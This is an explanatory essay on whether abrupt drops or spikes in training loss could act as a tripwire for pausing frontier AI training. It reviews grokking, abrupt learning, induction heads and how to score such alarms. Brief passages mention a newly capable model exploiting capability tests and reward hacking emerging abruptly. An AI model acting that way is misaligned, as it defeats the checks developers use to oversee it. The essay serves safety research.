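# Sudden changes in training loss as a signal to pause frontier AI training

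## What a loss curve shows and what a tripwire needs

The training loss of an AI model measures how badly the model predicts the data it is learning from. Developers compute it at every step of a training run and plot it. For a large language model, the curve mostly slopes smoothly downward for weeks or months, but sometimes it drops sharply within a few dozen steps, or shoots up and comes back down. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, might acquire dangerous abilities without anyone noticing. Some people who worry about this have suggested stopping the run when the loss changes suddenly, to find out what the model can now do.

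*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes checking loss and benchmark scores more and more often as a run approaches the level of the last frontier model, and stopping automatically on any "discontinuity, kink, or nonlinearity". Loss is an attractive signal partly because developers already have it, while good capability tests take staff and time. Pausing a run is also feasible. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in 2026, though its stated reason was to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It is still unclear whether a sudden change in loss has much to do with a capability jump, meaning a large improvement on some task within a short stretch of training.

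### How developers compute the loss

A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the training text. For example, suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). If the probability was 0.05, the loss is 3.0 nats, and if it was 1, the loss is zero.

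The figure on the curve is the average over a batch of text. For a sequence of T tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, where θ is the model's adjustable parameters and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before token t. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same sum without the minus sign and the division, and training maximises it.

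This averaging matters if the curve is to serve as an alarm. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and the probability the model assigns to the correct token in those cases suddenly rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.3 nats, which is enormous, but the average loss falls by only 0.0023, which would probably be lost in the normal variation between batches. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that visible breaks stand out as possible breakthroughs because the rest of the curve is so smooth, but that similar breakthroughs happen throughout training and are hidden when the loss is reduced to a single number.

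Developers also compute the loss on text kept out of training. The gap between training loss and held-out loss shows how far the model has memorised its data. In the first and longest stage of a large run, the gap is usually small because little of the data repeats. The main run in *Closing the Loop* (2026) used about 210 billion tokens from a corpus of 2.28 trillion, or about 9% of one pass. Every batch was new to the model when its loss was recorded, so the training loss was close to a held-out loss.

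Later stages differ because they can repeat data. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the same data three times, and experiments on small models often repeat a tiny dataset thousands of times. With that much repetition, training loss and loss on new examples can diverge for a long time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes two phenomena that people often confuse: abrupt learning, a sudden drop in training loss, and grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples after training loss has already settled. An alarm that monitors only training loss can catch abrupt learning but will miss grokking.

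Three shapes on the curve need names. A plateau is a stretch where the loss hardly moves. A loss drop is a fall much faster than the trend before it, often at the end of a plateau, and a loss spike is a sudden rise, usually brief, that comes from unstable training. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, show a striking drop from a performance test, in which a model of the Llama-2-7B design, trained from scratch, went from a loss of 4 to 2.5 in about 60 steps. Each of those steps used only eight samples, and they remark that such a dramatic improvement does not normally show up with much larger batches. Frontier runs use very large batches. (A colleague called the drop "the grokking moment", but since it was the training loss that fell, abrupt learning is the better name.)

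### The stages of a large run

A frontier model comes out of several kinds of training, and "the loss" does not mean the same thing in all of them. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lays out the sequence for a flagship with 375 billion parameters:

| Stage | What the developers did |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Next-token prediction on 15.1 trillion tokens, with a new data mix for the second phase |
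| Mid-training | The same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens, with inputs growing from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Five copies, each trained in one domain towards outputs that earned reward, then merged; 4.7 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitation of demonstrations, aimed at the gaps that remained; 8.6 days |

Other developers order and name the training stages differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), on another open family, puts fine-tuning before RL and adds preference tuning between them. The Laguna developers count mid-training as part of post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition. These differences affect which stages a rule that applies "during pre-training" would cover.

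In pre-training and mid-training, the loss is the cross-entropy above, but it depends on the text as well as the model. Computer code is more predictable than most prose, so switching to a mix with more code can lower the loss within a few steps without any change in the model. A planned cut in the learning rate, the size of each update, also tends to lower the loss quickly. The K2 Team made such a cut at the start of mid-training. A monitor without the schedule of these changes will raise an alarm at both. In fine-tuning, developers usually compute the loss only on the tokens of the desired answer, not the prompt, so its level isn't comparable with that of earlier stages. In RL, a verifier scores what the model did, and developers watch the reward. They may not track next-token loss at all, although the K2 Team used RL to train much of its model's skill at long tasks with tools.

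Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at particular points in training. The K2 Team released 380 of them across its six models. When checkpoints are available, anyone who finds a suspicious drop in loss can test the ones before and after it. The comparison is coarse if checkpoints are sparse, but it is the most direct way to learn whether anything besides the loss changed.

### Tripwires, from Bostrom to Karnofsky

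The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "tripwire" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down at signs of danger. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, a tripwire could test behaviour, ability or content. A behaviour test could be a fake internet connection that cuts the power when the system tries to use it. Monitoring content means inspecting the system's internal processes. To test ability, Bostrom imagined frequent automated tests that would lead to a slowdown or pause if the system came near a dangerous level or was improving unexpectedly fast. The loss-based proposals developed from that last condition, which makes the rate of change a trigger in its own right. Bostrom also warned that a tripwire adds no safety if impatient managers simply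 switch the system back on, and this applies to every later version.

LessWrong's *Tripwire* page keeps to this older sense, a device that detects signs of misalignment (aims its developers did not intend) and shuts the system down. By then, policy writers had come to use the word for a threshold of ability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains an idea that Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar there, had helped to develop: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) calls X a "tripwire capability" and proposes six, including the ability to guide a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon and the ability to automate AI research. Separate tests are needed to find out whether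 a model has crossed such a threshold.

Those tests range from expensive trials with human participants to quick question sets. The quick ones are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is very likely far from the threshold. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

A tripwire on a training signal works differently from one on test results. A test result shows whether the model can do a specific thing, but it covers only what somebody thought to test, at the moments when somebody ran the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that if an ability can appear after a little more training, testing intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance about the final model. The loss is available between tests, and it covers everything in the training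 text. It is also about as safe a measurement as exists. *Protecting against sudden capability jumps during training*, a proposal for phased testing, raises the worry that a model that has suddenly become very capable could exploit the tests, and suggests starting with something like a hundred multiple-choice questions to which the model can answer only A, B, C or D. Computing the loss gives the model even less opportunity to do harm, because it only assigns probabilities to text that already exists.

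A change in loss does not show which capability changed. The same drop of 0.05 nats could come from better handling of brackets or from a new grasp of software vulnerabilities. So it is reasonable to require a developer to test the model after a loss signal, perhaps pausing the run meanwhile, but the signal alone cannot establish that the model has crossed a threshold like Karnofsky's.

### Judging an alarm

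Whether a loss signal deserves even that role depends on four things that people can measure:

1. Does it coincide with capability jumps?
2. Does it come early enough to act on?
3. How often does it fire for nothing?
4. How often does it miss a jump?

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, gives definitions strict enough to use. The event is the first time a run passes a fixed score on the ability. Lead time is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm. A miss is a run in which the ability appears but the alarm never sounds. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the alarm sounds but the ability never appears.

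A signal can track a sudden change closely and still give little warning of it. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier (the work of "induction heads"). A rule that fired when the training loss crossed a threshold ranked the runs in almost exactly the order in which they learned this, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the rule was detecting the jump as it happened. Its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it fired 25 steps late, even though Howe had picked the most favourable threshold with hindsight. A signal from inside the model, the formation of a component that attends to the previous token, ranked the runs equally well with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of training.

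An alarm that sounds at the moment of the jump is still useful if the danger lies in releasing the model, because release is weeks or months away. Karnofsky's commitments are stricter. In the weapons example, a developer without adequate security should not even store a model that has the capability. If the alarm gives no lead time, that developer is already in breach when it sounds.

False alarms and misses need similar care, because capability jumps are rare and a bad monitor can score well when the events it should detect are rare. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied alarms for a different problem, language models whose answers collapse into endless repetition. Only a few percent of answers collapsed, so a monitor that never fired was highly accurate. A rule that fired only when an answer hit the length limit also scored almost perfectly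 on a standard measure, although by then it was too late to prevent the collapse. Their remedy is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first, set the threshold to match it on one set of data, and judge the monitor on another.

Real jumps in loss are rare enough that false alarms can outnumber them even when a monitor is seldom wrong. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps is checked every 100 steps and contains two real jumps. A monitor that never fires is right at 998 of the 1,000 checks. One that fires wrongly at just 1% of checks stops the run about ten times for no reason, leaving thousands of expensive chips idle each time. A frontier developer would also struggle to estimate the false-alarm rate, because it is training one very large model and has no other run to compare it with. Howe could build 33 small runs in which the ability could not form, by removing either the relevant data or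 the necessary part of the architecture.

The fifth question is whether the ability justifies a pause, since a signal could do well on the other four and still be no reason to stop. Karnofsky's criteria are a usable standard. The ability should connect to a plausible way of causing harm, the protections against it should be difficult enough to need preparation, and the possible damage should be very large. As a rough threshold, he looked for a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion. Copying a repeated sequence, which ordinary language models learn to do early in training, falls far short of this standard. Guiding a novice through weapons production would easily meet it, but that requires many separate skills, which may not emerge together or in a single visible step.

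## Experiments on small models: sudden learning and delayed generalisation

The clearest cases of loss and ability changing suddenly together come from models small enough to train on one graphics card in a few hours. Each model learns a single task with known right answers, so researchers can test its ability at any step and sometimes work out how it solves the task. Some experiments show abrupt learning, and others show grokking, where the ability appears long after the training loss has settled.

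### A plateau, then a drop

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers, mainly on the moving-window sum task. The model sees 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and must output 16 more. The first output is a copy of the first input. Each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). For example, an input that starts 5, 9, 14 should give an output that starts 5, 14, 6. Every training step used 256 new random sequences, so training loss and held-out loss were practically the same.

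The loss hardly moved between about steps 50 and 150, then fell quickly to its minimum as accuracy jumped. During the plateau the model already had a partial solution, in which it got the first output right but mostly repeated itself in the rest. By about step 50, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one. The internal vectors for different output positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point the same way.

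Meanwhile, the model's attention was improving. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. In this task, each output depends on only one or two inputs, and Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on those inputs. It rose smoothly from near 0 to near 0.8, and a noticeable part of the rise came while the loss was barely changing.

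They then changed the attention directly to test whether it was the bottleneck. When they multiplied the attention on the right inputs by ten from the start, the model learned sooner and its internal vectors never became as similar. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. In another test, they froze the embeddings and attention weights from a fully trained model and trained everything else from scratch, and the plateau disappeared. It remained when they supplied the trained embeddings alone, or the trained layers that process each position separately. This is strong evidence that, on this task, the model was stuck because it was slow to learn which inputs to attend to.

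Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out why this kind of learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose the answer depends on one token in a sequence of T. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token gets a share of only 1/T. The model has to learn both where to look and what to do with what it finds. At first, attention gets no useful training signal because the other weights are still uninformative, and those weights improve slowly because the relevant token is drowned out by the rest. Once both have moved a little, each speeds up the other, and the loss falls off a cliff. In their simplified model, the time to leave the plateau is

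$$T_{\text{escape}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

where d is the size of the vector for each token and ε is the fraction by which the loss must fall to count as an escape. Doubling the sequence length slightly more than doubles the plateau. In ordinary two-layer transformers the plateau grew with about the 0.8th power of sequence length, so doubling the length added roughly 74%. Repeating the relevant token within a sequence shortened the plateau. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* also reports longer plateaus with long contexts, on a different task.

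### Signals during the plateau

If a task is simple enough, the height of a loss plateau can show what the model has not yet learned. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) built a task in which each prompt has K possible answers and a short code in the prompt identifies the right one. At first the models did not use the code and spread their probability evenly over the K answers. The loss therefore stayed at ln K, or 3.0 nats for K = 20, for up to thousands of steps before dropping almost to zero.

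The model learned to solve nearly all the groups of prompts at about the same time. Halfway to the drop in loss, it could not reliably solve any of the 200 groups that Sahasrabudhe sampled, and at one and a half times the waiting time before the drop, it solved 99% of them. With K = 10, the share of solved groups rose from under 5% to over 80% between about steps 1,400 and 2,400, so a developer who checked often enough could catch a drop like this while it was still under way.

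Sahasrabudhe also found a signal that appears well before the loss drops. If shuffling the codes between prompts makes the loss worse, the model must have started to use them. On average, this effect appeared about halfway through the wait. In one run it appeared at step 2,750, while the loss did not drop until step 8,700. The halfway figure is rough, because most settings had only one run and waiting times varied a lot between random starting points. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps.

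Some internal signals appear too late to warn of a jump in performance. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a two-layer network to label an item by finding a similar, already labelled item in its input. Each input contained at most eight of the 32 possible labels. The network first learned to guess among the labels in the input, and its attention to those labels rose well before the jump. The two attention patterns that solve the task appeared only at the jump itself, so monitoring them would have given no advance warning. The earlier signal reflected the cruder strategy of guessing, and a model that has learned a cruder strategy is not necessarily close to learning the better one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, a study of transformers trained on random sequences with simple statistical rules, presents evidence that simpler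 solutions delay the final one.

Theoretical work also suggests that a model can keep learning while its loss barely changes, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence that learning has stopped. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and colleagues studied networks learning "sparse parity", the task of saying whether the number of ones in a few particular positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Using all but one of those positions gives answers no better than a coin toss, so accuracy can't reveal partial learning. Their analysis shows that training still steadily strengthens the correct solution. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves something similar for another simplified network, which learns useful features while its loss stays within 1% of the starting value.

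### Grokking on modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a different pattern. They took all the equations for division modulo 97, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of them, and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the model, so it had to learn the arithmetic from the equations alone. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half showed little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at close to a million steps. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

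The famous graph of this result has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the jump look more sudden than it was. Held-out accuracy may have taken several hundred thousand steps to climb. The training was also extremely repetitive, since half of the table is only 4,656 equations and a million steps with batches of 512 is roughly 110,000 passes over the same data.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network learns in a similar case, addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 = 7 because 120 is 7 more than 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using all of the training pairs at every step.

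The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock. It places each number at an angle on a circle and combines the two angles, so that going past 113 wraps around automatically. It then scores each possible answer c using terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

which are largest when c is the correct sum. With a single value of k, the wrong answers next to the correct one on the circle would score almost as well. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and their waves all peak together only at the right answer. As a check, Nanda and colleagues removed nearly everything except these five frequencies from the network's output, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made it much worse.

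This gave two "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly before an apparently sudden jump. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept, so it shows how well the clock method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it shows how well the network does without the clock method.

| Phase | Training loss | Held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
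|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, epochs 0–1,400 | Falls to near zero | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation, 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup, 9,400–14,000 | Near zero | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The middle phase matters most for an alarm, because both ordinary losses stay flat for about 8,000 epochs while the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the clock method, even on the examples it has memorised. In the last phase, with this general method already in place, weight decay (a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights) removes what is left of the memorised answers, and held-out accuracy jumps.

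Nanda and colleagues, however, needed the fully trained network to find out which frequencies to measure, and they wrote that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. A measure built for one network may also not suit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce different circuits for the same addition task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of how such frequencies emerge from a random start, but only for a two-layer network on this one task.

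### Can anyone forecast grokking?

The length of the delay depends heavily on the training settings. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of weight decay. Every run grokked at 0.1 and at 1.0, after about 12,700 steps on average at 0.1 and about 2,100 at 1.0. No run grokked at 0.01 or below.

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example of grokking, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that grokking does not require it, although the networks in Nanda and colleagues' experiments did need weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the overall size of the weights controls the delay in generalisation, but acknowledges contrary results, including grokking on images and film reviews while the weights were growing.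 Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The delay seems to depend on how a network is set up and trained at least as much as on the task.

Several studies in 2026 looked for warning signs that can be used without knowing the network's algorithm. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, roughly half the training budget, although its measure explained only about half of the variation in the time remaining. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), a measure of the shape of the loss surface spiked before grokking at every learning rate, on tasks that involved translating simple commands into actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. *Distributional Spectral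 Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested its alarm on new runs, of which five grokked and twelve did not. Lower thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones.

Howe tested alarms more harshly, on 466 grokking runs. An alarm that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on new runs of the same kind, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. It failed when Howe tuned it on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with a changed training recipe. The new recipe disturbed the same signals that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave thousands of steps of warning but was prone to false alarms. In a set of arithmetic runs where some networks built the relevant structure but never generalised, no alarm worked at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

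Another of Howe's measures seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it turned out to detect mostly the change of training recipe rather than the approaching jump. The long lead times in the other 2026 studies are encouraging, but I would not expect them to hold under a new recipe until they have been tested in a similar way.

### Grokking in language-model training

Large language models usually see most of their training text about once, so it was unclear whether anything like grokking could happen to them. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for it in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*). They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They matched groups of these passages with similar benchmark questions and found that accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the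 passages had flattened. Li, Fan and Zhou call this "local" grokking because it happened at different times for different groups of data.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks. After the loss on a passage had flattened, its route through the sub-networks kept becoming more similar to the routes of other passages. Measures of these routes correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, at 0.92 or more in absolute value in all four subject areas. Training loss had almost no correlation with accuracy in mathematics and code, and in the other two areas the correlation had the wrong sign, meaning that higher loss went with higher accuracy.

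These results suggest grokking but do not demonstrate it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the gains may not come from pre-training alone, and had no held-out set. Choosing passages because their loss flattened early also tends to make later benchmark gains look delayed. And with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily will be highly correlated, whether or not one gives warning of the other.

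Muckatira and colleagues' own experiment is cleaner, though much smaller. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on ordinary web text for 2,000 steps. They then tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one, for example "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They separated the examples whose key phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches") had appeared in the training text from those whose phrase had not. From 67 grammatical test sets, they selected six where a delay would be measurable, and found a delay in five of the six. In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the unfamiliar ones. Randomly splitting the examples into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay.

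This effect is much milder than the original grokking, and the model may have been trained on other examples of the grammatical rule even if a phrase was unfamiliar. The more important finding for a loss alarm is that overall training loss fell smoothly throughout, while different grammatical abilities improved at different times.

### What carries over to frontier runs

In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, an alarm on the training loss would have gone off as the model gained the ability, with no real lead time. In modular addition, the same alarm would have gone off during memorisation, thousands of epochs before the jump in generalisation, but not during the jump itself. That early alarm would not have been a useful forecast, because the networks with very weak weight decay also memorised their examples and never grokked. An alarm on held-out loss would have detected the jump, but only once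 it had begun.

Whether a network shows abrupt learning or delayed generalisation depends partly on how much data it has. Power and colleagues saw the longest delays when the dataset was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, the training and held-out curves moved together. Nanda and colleagues also found that, given enough examples, both losses dropped sharply at the same time, which is abrupt learning. Frontier pre-training uses huge datasets with little repetition, so it is more like the experiments with more data. Classic grokking is therefore a poor model for it, and training loss is a reasonable curve to watch. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is somewhat closer to the grokking experiments, but it still involves only a few passes over the data, far fewer than the 110,000 in those experiments.

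The bigger obstacle is that these models learn only one task. When all the training data is addition, learning to add lowers the overall loss. In a language model, the same improvement would be hidden because the loss is averaged over many kinds of text, as the smooth curves in Muckatira and colleagues' experiment illustrate.

Gopalani and Hu looked for their plateau symptoms in real language models. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the internal vectors for different outputs became nearly parallel within a few steps of training, and many answers were one token repeated. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average similarity between these vectors fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600. So the symptoms occur outside toy tasks, but they disappear very early in training, long before a model could do anything dangerous.

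Internal progress measures avoid the averaging problem, but researchers have to know what to measure, and Zucchet and colleagues point out that they can typically derive such measures only after an ability has emerged. Nanda and colleagues could do this for modular addition because they could train a network to completion, work out how it did the task, and then go back through its checkpoints. A developer worried about an ability that no model has yet shown has no trained model with that ability to study.

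## Visible loss drops in language models: induction heads and grammar

Averaging the loss over many kinds of text hides most of what a language model learns, but researchers have traced two visible drops to particular abilities. One is copying patterns from earlier in a text, which GPT-style models learn soon after training begins. The other is English grammar in BERT, an older type of model. Both drops recurred across training runs, and in both cases researchers saw structure forming inside the model at about the same time. This is the best evidence that a sudden drop in a language model's overall loss can mean it has learned to do something new.

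### How an induction head works

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention to earlier tokens. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is A B ... A.

1. A "previous-token head" in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of B now carries the information that A came before it.
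2. The induction head, working at the second A, searches earlier positions for one whose record matches A. It finds B, attends to it and raises the probability of B as the next token.

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier layer to record, at B's position, that A came before B. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on a string of random tokens repeated twice. Researchers use such strings to find induction heads.

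*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) illustrates the effect with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. "The Dursleys" takes four tokens, and once induction heads had formed, the model was much better at predicting the last one, "leys", because the name had appeared before. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and the model predicted it again.

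### The bump in the loss curve

The team at the AI company Anthropic studied 34 transformers with between 1 and 40 layers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. No model saw the same training text twice. The team saved 200 checkpoints of each small model over about 10 billion tokens, but only 14 or 15 of each of the six larger models, mostly at doubling intervals.

They were interested in in-context learning, by which they meant how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. Their score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts:

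$$S = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Later tokens are easier to predict, so the score is negative, and a wider gap means the model makes better use of earlier tokens. Early in training the gap was less than 0.15 nats. It grew to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then hardly changed for the rest of training. For a large model, this window comes about 1–2% of the way through the run. The choice of positions 50 and 500 was fairly arbitrary, but other positions gave similar results.

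Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss also showed a small "bump", where it fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Small models trained only on books went through the same change as those trained on a broader mix. Olsson and colleagues looked for a scheduled change in the training settings that could explain the bump, and found none that matched its timing.

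The gap ended up at about 0.4 nats in both the two-layer models and the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. In-context learning may have kept developing even though the gap stayed flat, since predictions at the 50th token keep improving and a gap of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a better starting point. But a developer who monitored the gap would see one jump near the start and then almost no change, even if the model went on to find much more sophisticated ways of using its context.

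### How strong is the link to in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They give six lines of evidence and grade each one. These are their grades for the weaker claim that induction heads are responsible for some of it:

| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
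| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Not tested |
| The same heads also perform more abstract tasks | Not graded | Plausibility |
| The mechanism explains why the heads should help | Strong, mechanistic | Medium, mechanistic |
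| Large models behave like small ones | Not applicable | Analogy |

The architectural change was a neat test. An attention head finds relevant positions by comparing what it needs with a vector at each position, called a key. The researchers let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the blending weight σ(α), which lies between 0 and 1. The blending gives a single layer information about preceding tokens that it would otherwise lack. One-layer models with this change showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. These results suggest that induction heads are involved in the jump.

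The strongest evidence came from switching off individual attention heads in trained models, which the team did more than 50,000 times. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Small models that also had feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, lost in-context learning too when induction heads were switched off, but interactions between the layers made it harder to tell how much of it the heads explained. The team did not run these tests on the full-scale models.

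The evidence for the largest model consists of examples. Some of its heads copied random sequences, as the definition requires, but also performed more abstract tasks. One matched words between English, French and German. Another found earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one, and put about 65% of its attention on the right ones. Copying heads could therefore plausibly support much more than literal repetition, but a few chosen heads aren't enough to establish how much.

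Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently checked the mechanism in two-layer models. When its researchers replaced a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token, they recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. A simple copying rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens added another 10%. Even in a tiny model, the two-step account describes the induction head less accurately than the previous-token head.

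In large models, the evidence that induction heads improve in-context learning is still mainly correlational. Some other development might produce both, such as the model first learning to combine heads across layers, which would make several new mechanisms possible at once. This uncertainty matters a lot for a theory of how models work but less for an alarm, which requires only that the loss drop and the ability arrive together.

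The sparse checkpoints are a bigger problem for using loss drops as an alarm. Most of the large models had one checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. These checkpoints show that the loss drop and the ability appeared in the same window, but they are much too far apart to show which came first.

### Why abrupt changes matter for safety

Olsson and colleagues thought the bump itself was relevant to safety. Abilities such as multi-digit addition sometimes form abruptly as models train or grow, so undesired or dangerous behaviour might do the same. They cite reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how people score it, as one safety problem that can emerge abruptly. Abrupt changes also give researchers and society less chance to prepare. They hoped that studying one such change closely, down to the components responsible, would help researchers understand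 other abrupt changes.

Olsson and colleagues were also concerned about in-context learning because a model that adapts to its context can behave differently after a long text without further training, which makes its behaviour harder to anticipate. Some researchers fear that this adaptation could involve an optimisation process inside the model with aims of its own. The team found no evidence of such a process, and in small models the main mechanism was the much simpler copying rule.

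The first argument gives a good reason to look for warning signs of abrupt changes, but it doesn't show that the overall loss will provide them. According to the same paper, the emergence of arithmetic, one of its examples of an abrupt change, would be microscopic on the loss curve.

### Forecasting the bump from the training settings

Developers can now estimate when induction heads will form before they start training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of text while varying the batch size (sequences per update) and the context size (tokens per sequence). They added six public models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. From 35 models in all, they fitted this formula:

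$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

U is the number of updates before induction heads emerge, B is the batch size and C is the context size. Model size made no measurable difference to U. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the heads emerged after about 3,200 updates at a batch size of 16 and about 810 at a batch size of 512. The larger batch still required about eight times as much text.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens at emergence. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both token counts are updates multiplied by the same batch and context sizes. In more informative tests on held-out models, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates, which is still very good for a rule with two inputs.

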